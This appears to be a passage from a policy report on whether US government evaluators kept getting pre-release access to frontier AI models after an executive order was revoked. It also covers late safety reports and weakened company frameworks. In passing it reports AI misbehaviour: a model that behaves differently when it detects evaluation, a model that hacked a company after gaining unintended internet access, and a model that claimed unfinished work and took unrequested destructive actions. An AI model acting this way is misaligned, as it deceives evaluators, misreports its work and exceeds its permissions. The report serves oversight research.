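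The revised agreements appear to be no more enforceable than the originals. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in mid-2026, noted that the leading AI companies had no legal obligation to listen to CAISI's staff.

In the same announcement, NIST said CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. This is the best available indication of how much testing CAISI had done. If the count began with the memoranda in August 2024, it averages about two evaluations a month over 20 months. Less than five of those months fell before the revocation, so most of the evaluations came after it unless US AISI tested at a far higher rate at the start.

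It is unclear from the number how many evaluations were of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The number also appears to include evaluations done both before and after release, and one model could account for several of them. It is good evidence that testing as a whole did not collapse, but it does not prove that either company gave early access to every major model.

The agreement with Anthropic also outlasted a serious dispute between the company and the government. On 27 February 2026, Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after it disagreed with the Defense Department over how the military could use Claude, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). A federal judge temporarily blocked the directive in March, and in May the spokesperson still described the testing partnership as continuing. Anthropic may have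 seen an advantage in staying on good terms with the part of the government that understood its models best, and CAISI may have wanted access more as the models became more capable.

### Access release by release

The table lists models individually because general statements about a partnership can hide gaps. "Not checked" means that US evaluators may or may not have had access before release. "Not stated" means that an account of a test omits the detail. No release is labelled "not tested", which would require evidence that US evaluators had no access before launch.

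| Release | Date | US test before release | What US evaluators tested | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| o3 | April 2025 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Yes | Safeguards against jailbreaks | Types of weakness and fixes, without separate results for each model |
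| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Early access, with red-teaming after release | Security of the product | Two flaws, an attack that worked about half the time, and a fix within one business day |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | Yes | Safeguards against jailbreaks | As for Opus 4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Not checked | Not checked | UK AISI's work on biological safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, to about 50 partners | Not checked | Not checked | Anthropic confirmed discussions with US officials |
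| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Apparently tested close to release, exact timing not stated | Not stated | Weaknesses found by UK AISI, none credited to CAISI |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| GPT-5.6 | Mid-2026 | Not checked | Not checked | Weaknesses found by UK AISI, none credited to CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | By September 2026 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

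The three releases between February and April 2025 matter most for judging the revocation, because any immediate effect would have appeared there. The companies' later descriptions provide some evidence that access continued through those months. In September 2025 Anthropic described a collaboration "over the past year" that had grown from initial consultations into continuing access at various stages of a model's development. OpenAI likewise described more than a year of evaluations by CAISI. Neither company mentioned an interruption, but companies rarely do in an article about a successful partnership, and both descriptions are compatible with a pause of two or three months. The evidence that evaluators had access by the middle of 2025 is much stronger than the evidence that they never lost it.

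There is less public evidence of testing for 2026. Transformer reported that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none from CAISI. Two people familiar with CAISI's role told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models as it always had, but in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. The cards therefore don't establish that CAISI had lost access or found nothing, because its findings may have stayed inside the government or gone to the companies in confidence.

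It is hard to establish, for example, whether US evaluators got early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview to about 50 partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The following month MeriTalk reported that Anthropic had confirmed discussions with US officials about the model, but this does not establish that officials tested it. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders. The Congressional Research Service quotes the company as saying that it released Mythos 5 "in collaboration with" the US government. Three days later the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to both models, and Anthropic took them offline for all customers.

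According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline. The models had been out for just three days when that happened, so the test could have come shortly before or after the launch. If CAISI first received the model that late, it would have had very little time to find problems and even less to get them fixed. But it may equally have been working with earlier versions for weeks. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists CAISI among the organisations that have tested its models, but that general statement doesn't show when this test took place.

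Anthropic showed later in the year that a developer can withhold early access to a particular model whenever it likes. The company declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, which caused concern inside the British government, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). A year earlier, Anthropic had credited UK AISI and CAISI with materially improving the security of its systems. The refusal is not evidence that Anthropic also turned CAISI away, but the American agreement appears to be just as voluntary, so the company could presumably have done so without breaking any law.

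## What did Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI do?

Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI released major models in 2025 and early 2026 without any announced agreement to let US government evaluators test them. On 5 May 2026, more than fifteen months after the revocation, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Microsoft and xAI. Meta still had no agreement in late June, and it is unclear whether it signed one later.

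When the reporting duty ended, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to give the government access to their models, so their behaviour mostly shows whether companies keep voluntary promises. Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were not required to give access and had not announced any agreement to do so. Whether officials saw their models early depended on what each company wanted and how hard the government pressed.

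### Releases without an agreement

Google, Meta and Microsoft had joined the White House commitments of July 2023, but they could keep their promise of outside testing by hiring a private firm. xAI was not among the seven companies that first joined.

The table lists the companies' main releases before the May 2026 agreements. "Not checked" means the same as in the table for OpenAI and Anthropic.

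| Company | Main releases | Announced US agreement at the time | Tests by US evaluators | Tests by UK evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 3 (February 2025), Grok 4 (July 2025) | None | Not checked | Not checked |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 (March 2025), Gemini 3 (November 2025) | None | Not checked | Not checked |
| Meta | Llama 4 (April 2025) | None | Not checked | Not checked |
| Meta | Muse Spark (April 2026) | None | None named in the summary of Meta's report | None named in the summary of Meta's report |
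| Microsoft | MAI-1-preview (August 2025) | None | Not checked | Not checked |

The US government has released little information for the fourth column. When NIST announced the May agreements, it said CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations but did not name the models. The Romanian news agency Mediafax, drawing on Euronews, also reported in *SUA vor testa modelele AI înainte de lansare* that American authorities had not specified which models they had tested. Some of the evaluations could have been of versions of Gemini or Grok. Developers can choose to disclose more. Mediafax also reported that OpenAI had confirmed giving the government GPT-5.5 for national security testing before its public launch.

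News reports differed on whether Google, Microsoft and xAI had worked with CAISI before. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* said the new agreements built on earlier partnerships between CAISI and "the companies", which readers could take to mean these three. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identified the earlier partners as OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk's reading is better, because NIST was referring to partnerships it had "previously announced", and the ones it announced in August 2024 were with OpenAI and Anthropic. The other three companies may still have had informal contact with CAISI, since NIST called the new arrangements "expanded" collaborations and Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* used the phrase "new and expanded partnerships".

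Government evaluators don't need an agreement to test a model after its release. They can use the public version of Gemini or Grok like any other customer, but they will be testing the model together with its safeguards. Meta published the weights of Llama 4, so anyone could download the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. An evaluator could therefore have tested Llama 4 thoroughly without Meta's help, but only after its release. Early access matters most for models like this, because the developer can't recall or fix copies that are already in circulation.

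Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI could have let UK AISI test a model early without a US agreement, as Anthropic did before it signed any agreement with the US government. Microsoft announced agreements with UK AISI and the US government in May 2026 and described both as new.

Grok 3 is the closest case to a direct test of the revocation's effect, because it was very probably above the order's threshold and xAI launched it within a month of the reporting requirement ending. However, the requirement covered only reports, so revoking it did not remove any right to examine the model.

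### Meta's private testing

Meta's Muse Spark is an example of how much testing a company can do without an agreement with the government. When Meta launched the model, it also issued the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, a revised set of internal rules. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta promised to evaluate models before and after adding safeguards, release only those that met the framework's standards, and publish reports on the results. It did not mention government testing there.

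Unlike Llama 4, Muse Spark was available at launch only through Meta's own products, and Meta did not release its weights. In Meta's tests, the model did substantially better than human experts on advanced evaluations of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* says the company could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would substantially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack. Meta therefore rated the unprotected model "high risk". After adding safeguards, it lowered the rating to "moderate or lower", the level at which its framework allows release.

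Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk were the main decision-makers on these ratings. They may have judged the evidence well, but they worked for the company that wanted to launch the model. Government testers with access to classified knowledge of weapons and no product to sell could have given a second opinion.

Meta brought in outside testers. A team of human red-teamers found a handful of working jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them in its assistant before launch. Apollo Research, a private evaluation organisation, found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had observed, meaning that the model often recognised it was being tested. Such a model might behave better in tests than in ordinary use.

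In its own follow-up, Meta found that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the launch decision. The model's outputs expressed suspicion of a test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks, but in only 2.0% of samples from Meta's internal ones. Its training data may have included public tests or discussions of them. This is one practical argument for government testing in classified settings, where the questions are much less likely to have leaked into training data.

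Meta had more reason to seek independent testing when it released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July 2026. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) states that, before safeguards, the company could no longer rule out high risk in cybersecurity either. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, the new version solved 92.9% on the first attempt, compared with 65.4% for the original Muse Spark. On CyScenarioBench, one of the tests Meta used for complex real-world attacks, it scored 0.5%, compared with 26% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Meta let a small group of external users try the model before launch, but they were early customers rather than evaluators looking for dangerous capabilities.

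Irregular, an independent company that Meta used for cybersecurity evaluations, accidentally gave one of Meta's models access to the internet. *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reported in August that the model then broke into another company's systems through a security flaw. The Information, a technology publication, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Irregular attributed the incident to the same fault in its test environment that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. A government evaluator could make the same mistake, so the incident alone is not a reason to prefer government testers to private ones. It confirms that Meta was paying outsiders to look for dangerous cyber capabilities while it had no announced agreement with CAISI.

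### The agreements of 5 May 2026

NIST gave a single description of its agreements with all five companies. The agreements appear to have the same general structure, though each company may have negotiated its own details.

| Element | What NIST described | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment evaluation | CAISI can test a model before the public can use it | How long before launch CAISI gets the model |
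| Post-deployment assessment | CAISI can test the model again after release | How often, and after which updates |
| Research | Joint work on measuring capabilities and improving security | Which projects each company has joined |
| Reduced safeguards | Developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards weakened or removed | Whether any company has to |
| Classified settings | Tests can take place in classified environments | Which models CAISI tests there |
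| Other agencies | Staff from across government can take part, and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce | Which agencies see which company's model |

The agreements also support "information-sharing" and "voluntary product improvements", according to NIST. Because the improvements are voluntary, CAISI can tell a developer about a flaw, but the developer decides what to do. NIST did not mention any power to delay a release or any commitment to publish results. It said the agreements were flexible enough for the parties to respond quickly to advances in AI. That is sensible when a new type of model can make last year's tests obsolete, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to know what the companies have agreed to.

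Microsoft described its agreement in more detail. It plans to work with CAISI and NIST on "adversarial assessments" to find unexpected behaviour, ways to misuse a system, and the conditions under which it fails. The partners intend to develop shared datasets and procedures so that different teams can repeat one another's tests. They will also draw on research by Microsoft's red team into detecting models that someone has tampered with.

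Microsoft described a somewhat different programme with UK AISI. It covers methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities, the effectiveness of safeguards, and how conversational AI affects people in sensitive situations. Both agreements include testing of Microsoft's most advanced models, but much of the American work seems to be about improving the tests. The American agreement therefore does not prove that CAISI now examines every Microsoft model before release.

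Testing Microsoft's own models would also not fully cover Copilot, its AI assistant, which has relied heavily on OpenAI's models. US evaluators could already test those models under OpenAI's agreement, but they would still have reason to examine Copilot separately, because a product can have security flaws that the underlying model does not, as CAISI found with ChatGPT agent.

### Why the agreements came in May 2026

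Officials presented the agreements as part of the administration's existing AI policy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it seventeen tasks, including national security evaluations, according to NIST. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, said the collaborations would help it expand its work "at a critical moment". This explains why CAISI wanted more partners, but it does not explain the timing of the agreements very well, since the Action Plan was already more than nine months old.

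Microsoft's stated reason was that testing for national security risks requires expertise that only bodies such as CAISI, UK AISI and the agencies they work with have. The company also expected government evaluations to help it spot risks in Copilot early, including cyberattacks that use AI, Mediafax reported. The argument about expertise is plausible, since a software company has no reason to employ nerve agent specialists. But it applied equally in 2025, when Microsoft had no announced agreement.

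By May, AI models seemed more dangerous. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview a month earlier because of its hacking abilities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that the agreements came one day after reports that Mythos had prompted the administration to consider an executive order making pre-release review mandatory.

Those reports are very unlikely to have caused the agreements, because three companies would have needed more than a day to negotiate terms that include classified testing. But the companies may have known about the plan earlier and seen a voluntary agreement as a good way to avoid a compulsory one. They might equally have concluded from Mythos that they needed help. If the prospect of a mandate influenced them, the agreements are weaker evidence that companies give access without legal pressure. Neither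 NIST nor Microsoft mentioned the possible order when they announced the agreements, so its role remains a guess.

### Meta, Amazon and Nvidia after May

Tom's Hardware wrote that every major American frontier laboratory was now taking part in voluntary pre-release testing, but the five it counted did not include Meta. Seven weeks later, on 24 June, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was publicly pressing Meta to submit its models, and that OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting their latest models for review. This is the best indication that Google's agreement was leading to actual tests, although it does not establish which versions of Gemini the government received.

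Meta was the only major developer that had not agreed to share its models voluntarily with the federal government, according to a Reuters report cited in the Turkish newspaper Sabah's article *ABD’den Meta’ya denetim baskısı*. Meta replied that it shared the aim of advancing American leadership in AI and expected to sign soon. It released Muse Spark 1.1 fifteen days after Hale's report. Preparing a model for CAISI was probably not the obstacle, because Meta had already made a version without refusal training for its own tests, and other developers were giving the government much the same kind of model.

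In early August the White House invited Meta to discuss a new set of voluntary cybersecurity tests, a company spokesperson confirmed in Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). The invitation does not show that Meta had signed an agreement or given CAISI a model. Officials told developers that the tests would not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Pardesi and Dey gave Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron as examples. The government could still test these models on its own once they were public, but by then it would be too late to fix every copy.

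Meta and Nvidia later joined a different voluntary arrangement. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) reported on 30 September that six companies had signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a 3 December meeting with officials to form internal safety monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They would also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

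The accord is not comparable to the May agreements because its auditors work for the companies that hire them, and none of the milestones from the December meeting involves giving government evaluators a model. An auditor might check well whether Meta follows its own rules, but that would not let CAISI run its own tests on Meta's next model.

Amazon does not appear in NIST's May announcement or in CNA's list of companies at the December meeting, even though it had joined the July 2023 commitments. If Reuters was right that Meta was the only major developer without an agreement, either Amazon had an unannounced agreement or Reuters did not consider it a major developer. The same question applies to Nvidia. This evidence does not show that either company is a CAISI testing partner.

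### More partners after the revocation than before it

Two developers had announced testing agreements with the US government when Trump revoked the order. By 5 May 2026, 470 days later, five had. The order's reporting duty was evidently not necessary for companies to agree to give access.

But the number of partners is a poor guide to how many models the evaluators saw. Google and xAI released two generations of their main models during those 470 days, and Meta released Llama 4 and Muse Spark. The government did not say in May whether it had tested any of these models. A count of agreements also leaves out any tests done without one.

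Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had no announced agreements with US evaluators even before the order was revoked in January 2025, so the revocation alone does not explain this gap. If the order had stayed in force, officials who received regular reports of planned training runs might have asked for access sooner, but the companies could still have refused.

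## Did companies keep publishing their safety test results?

Most leading developers kept publishing safety test results after the revocation, but some reports came late, contained little or never appeared. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its safety report, OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, and xAI launched Grok 4 without one. Other models released in the same months had prompt reports, and by 2026 some companies were publishing more than they had a year earlier. This looks more like companies diverging in how much they publish than like a general decline.

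Executive Order 14110 never required companies to publish their safety test results. But outsiders can observe publication far better than they can observe reporting to the government or government access, because anyone can check whether a company has put a system card on its website.

The voluntary promises that companies made in July 2023 to issue public reports remained in place after the revocation. Google and xAI were among the companies that made similar promises at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul text allowed companies to withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. According to *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), companies were supposed to share those details with their home government instead. For American companies, this was a loose voluntary counterpart to the order's reporting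 duty, and it remained in place after the order ended.

### Late and missing reports in 2025

| Model | Release | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Late March 2025 | Six-page model card, 16 April | About three weeks |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | OpenAI planned no report |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | Technical safety report | A day at most |
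| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | None by 17 July | At least eight days |

The July 2023 commitments covered models more powerful than any then available. Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it had little basis for arguing that the model was too weak to be covered. On 2 April a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that documentation was "forthcoming". Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) two weeks later.

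Google called the charge that it had broken its promises "inaccurate", according to Kahn and Nolan (2025) in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. The model was still a "preview", and the company planned to publish a detailed technical report once the whole model family was generally available. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) adds that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. According to a footnote on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, the earlier Gemini 2.0 Pro was released "as an experimental model only".

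The passages of the 2023 commitments that Nolan and Kahn quote set no deadline, so Google could argue that it had kept to their wording. Its case is weaker on substance, because people could already use the preview through two Google products, and Google was offering the model widely to American college students. Someone looking for help with a weapon could try the model even while it was still a preview.

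Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, offered two explanations for the late model card and its lack of red-team results. Google might not have finished its safety tests, or it might have finished them but withheld the results until the full release. The second explanation is more likely if Google's statement about testing before release was accurate. It is also less alarming, because Google would at least have tested the model before releasing it.

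In the April card, Google promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". Its 9 May update dropped that promise from the introduction, though the company may have moved it to another document.

OpenAI had a better argument for GPT-4.1, at least on the wording of the July 2023 commitments, which probably did not cover the model. OpenAI called it "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. But GPT-4.1 scored higher than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on coding benchmarks (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4.1*). Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had found certain risks, which the company judged low enough for release. Without a new report, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1's risks were also low enough.

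The o3 and o4-mini report, which followed within days, partly filled the gap, because if a stronger model stays below a danger threshold, a weaker one probably does too. But a model that is weaker on most benchmarks can still be better at a particular dangerous task.

OpenAI's lapse with GPT-4.1 followed another that year, when the company released Deep Research, a tool that carries out research online, weeks before publishing its system card. Meta published a model card for Llama 4 in April, but critics found it short and lacking in detail, much like Google's.

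xAI gave no explanation at all. It launched Grok 4 late on 9 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI sets AI benchmark records with new reasoning-optimized Grok 4* (2025), and Willison remarked within days that the model had no card. The company did not answer when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether a card existed or would appear. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said the company had run tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". He worked for a competitor, but his complaint was reasonable: nobody outside xAI could judge which tests it had run or whether it had run them properly.

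Nolan also reported that xAI had released earlier versions of Grok without disclosing safety tests. xAI broke the Seoul promise with Grok 4, but this was not a clear change in its behaviour, so it is a poor example of a company that stopped publishing because the order was revoked.

The lapses by Google and OpenAI fit that explanation somewhat better, since both companies had usually published safety information for their most powerful models. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thought safety standards were falling across the industry because companies felt more pressure to be first. Nolan and Kahn added that the Trump administration had signalled a lighter approach to regulation and had already rescinded Biden's order. Neither Google nor OpenAI cited politics as a reason, but they would have had little to gain by saying so if politics had played a part.

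### What the scorecards measured

A systematic count is more useful than individual lapses for judging the industry as a whole, but the most detailed study of the White House commitments describes the situation before the revocation. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) scored the 16 companies that had joined the commitments by July 2024. It used 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the eight commitments, such as whether a company used outside red-teamers. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it met the indicator. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

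The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, or four points. The two scorers initially agreed 75.6% of the time, compared with about half the time if they had awarded points at random at the overall rate. The scoring left room for judgement, so the one-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic means little.

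The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results section. The lower figure must be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five earned more than two of the three available points, which limits the average to 20.8%. A zero does not prove poor security, since the companies had promised to protect their weights but not to publish how they did it, and publishing too much could help thieves.

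Companies averaged 34.4% on rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities, the next weak area. The highest average, 92.2%, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many companies earned those points automatically because they made no models that generate either.

All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps market them, but even OpenAI missed the points for reporting its model's limitations and appropriate uses. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because of their memoranda with US AISI. A company could therefore score fairly well on publication without any known arrangement for government access.

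Wang and colleagues scored companies using information available up to 31 December 2024, 20 days before the revocation. Scores already varied widely while the order was in force. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. These scores cannot show whether companies changed course after the revocation, but they could serve as a baseline for a later study. xAI was not included because it had not joined the White House commitments.

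A second assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), covered written promises rather than behaviour. Researchers from the risk management group SaferAI examined 12 safety frameworks, which are the companies' policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. They used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

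These scores are low, but the standard is demanding, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. Even so, most companies could have improved a great deal by copying one another. The researchers calculated that a company matching the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Many frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, which makes it hard to tell when a company has broken its promise.

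Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks over time without a clear justification. Of these assessments, theirs comes closest to showing a retreat. However, they tracked revisions to each framework and did not compare the industry before and after January 2025. They also scored the written frameworks, and a company with a vague framework may still test its models well.

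Two recurring indices could in principle show more about how disclosure changed. Wang and colleagues describe the Foundation Model Transparency Index as an annual assessment with 100 indicators covering how developers build their models, what the models can do, and how people use them. Its 2023 and 2024 editions provide a baseline from before the revocation. But safety testing is only one part of the index, so a developer's total score could fall because it disclosed less about its training data, even if it published as many safety results as before.

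The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, produces the AI Safety Index, which covers 33 indicators in six areas. According to Nolan, the Summer 2025 edition found that OpenAI and Anthropic had become more transparent, but that no major company was adequately addressing the risks of advanced models. The transparency finding is some evidence against a general retreat, but other companies may have become less transparent, and the finding does not show what effect the revocation had.

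### Changes to the promises themselves

In early March 2025, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, reported that Anthropic had deleted its Biden-era commitments from its Transparency Hub, a web page that tracks the company's voluntary promises. The deleted text included pledges to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Separate commitments on sexual abuse imagery remained.

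Anthropic's Jack Clark replied that the company had not meant to remove the commitments and was working on a fix. "This isn't a change in substance", he wrote, adding that Anthropic still followed them. Its later publication record supports his claim. In August 2025 Anthropic stated on the Hub that it published a system card or similar document with each new model family, and it repeated this in July 2026. Both times, it linked the practice to the Seoul commitments and a code of conduct agreed by the G7 countries, neither of which depended on which US administration was in office.

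Anthropic made a much more important change on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in September 2023. Under the original policy, the company would pause training and deployment if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities, and resume only once it had strengthened them enough. The new version removed that unconditional commitment, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy*. The Greek Courier (2026) reported that Anthropic now relies on "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals and grades its own progress towards them.

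The company argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This is a serious objection to pausing alone. But Anthropic had considered the same competitors, or should have, when it made the original pledge, and much of the pledge's value was that it did not depend on what they did. *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* describes a cycle in which weaker commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies a reason to weaken their commitments further.

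OpenAI had moved in a similar direction ten months earlier. In the week it released GPT-4.1, it revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests for catastrophic risks. Kahn and Nolan reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. It also stopped treating persuasion, such as convincing people of misinformation, as a category to assess before release. Some governance experts were alarmed, while others praised OpenAI for making its process clearer. Stelling and colleagues later warned that standards across the industry could slip if companies measured their risks against their competitors'.

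By July 2026, Anthropic had given up its firm commitment to pause but was telling the public more about its decisions. It was issuing Risk Reports every three to six months, which it had not listed among its publications in August 2025. The reports cover how its models could cause harm, the safeguards in place, and the company's reasons for continuing to develop and deploy the models. Independent outsiders can review the reports.

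### Diverging records in 2026

Several leading companies published more over time after the revocation, which suggests that it did not cause a general retreat from publication. Meta followed Llama 4's thin card with a much fuller report on Muse Spark. The trade publication Forkast reported that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 described cases in which the model claimed to have done work it had not done, or took destructive actions its user had not asked for.

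xAI was less consistent. On 7 April 2026 it published xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which covers malicious use and loss of control. It also gives methods and results for tests of dangerous capabilities, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. This was the kind of document that Grok 4 had lacked at launch. Three months later the company, by then called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 with no model card, system card or safety benchmarks, Forkast reported. A card may have followed, but the company had evidently not made prompt publication a habit.

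Even a detailed card is limited evidence of good testing. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. A company that publishes more may just be more candid than a competitor that tests as much. If Hendrycks' statement about Grok 4 is true, xAI tested the model for dangerous capabilities and did not publish the results.

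It is also hard to say how much worse 2025 was than earlier years. Wang and colleagues scored whether companies had published safety information, but not how soon after a release. A fair comparison would need the release date of every major model since July 2023, the date of its first safety report and the tests described there. Without those earlier dates, Google's three-week delay in April 2025 is clear evidence that it published late, but much weaker evidence that it had become slower since the order ended.

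## How did the US government's testing body change?

The US government's testing body kept evaluating frontier models after the revocation, but it became more focused on national security, less stable and less free to publish. US AISI became CAISI in June 2025. Two of its heads left between April and July 2026, and in June 2026 the White House reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments of models. It later resumed publishing them, at least for Chinese models.

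These changes affect how we judge the developers, because testing would have fallen if CAISI had run out of staff, even if every company had been willing to cooperate.

### From US AISI to CAISI

The first threat was to the institute's staff. In February 2025, a month after the revocation, reports emerged of planned layoffs at NIST and US AISI. Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department had confirmed the plans when Fortune (2025) covered them. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, said the cuts would save a trivial amount and leave the country less able to notice when AI might create nuclear or biological dangers. Later that year, CIO Dive wrote that proposed cuts to NIST's budget and the loss of key staff had raised doubts about the agency's capacity.

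The institute was under strain but could still test. Its staff found the two security flaws in ChatGPT agent that July. In mid-2026 its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led model alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer wrote that the institute's technical staff were widely regarded as among the best in Washington.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June 2025. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes him as saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. US AISI, however, had no power to limit anyone.

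The testing body changed less in practice than the announcement implied. According to NIST (2025), CAISI stayed within NIST and would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their models. Its new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems, looking for backdoors (hidden ways to control a system) and opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

The table compares CAISI's mission and work with the areas that US AISI and its British counterpart covered earlier, in their two joint tests of late 2024.

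| Area | Joint tests in 2024 | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber capabilities | Covered | Continued |
| Biological risks | Covered | Continued |
| Chemical weapons | Not covered | Named in the mission |
| Safeguards against jailbreaks | Covered for Claude | Continued |
| Agent hijacking | Not covered | Tested on ChatGPT agent and a Chinese model |
| Software and AI development | Covered | Not named in the mission |
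| Censorship and propaganda in Chinese models | Not covered | Added, but reportedly missing from the evaluations of mid-2026 |

If CAISI dropped any area, it was most likely software and AI development, which bears on how far AI could speed up its own progress. The centre's mission is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST's web page for the body under its latest name. "Such as" allows for other work, and the same page links to a post on AI agents that cheat in evaluations. CAISI may therefore have kept testing AI development skills without listing them as a priority.

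### A small budget and more than 40 evaluations

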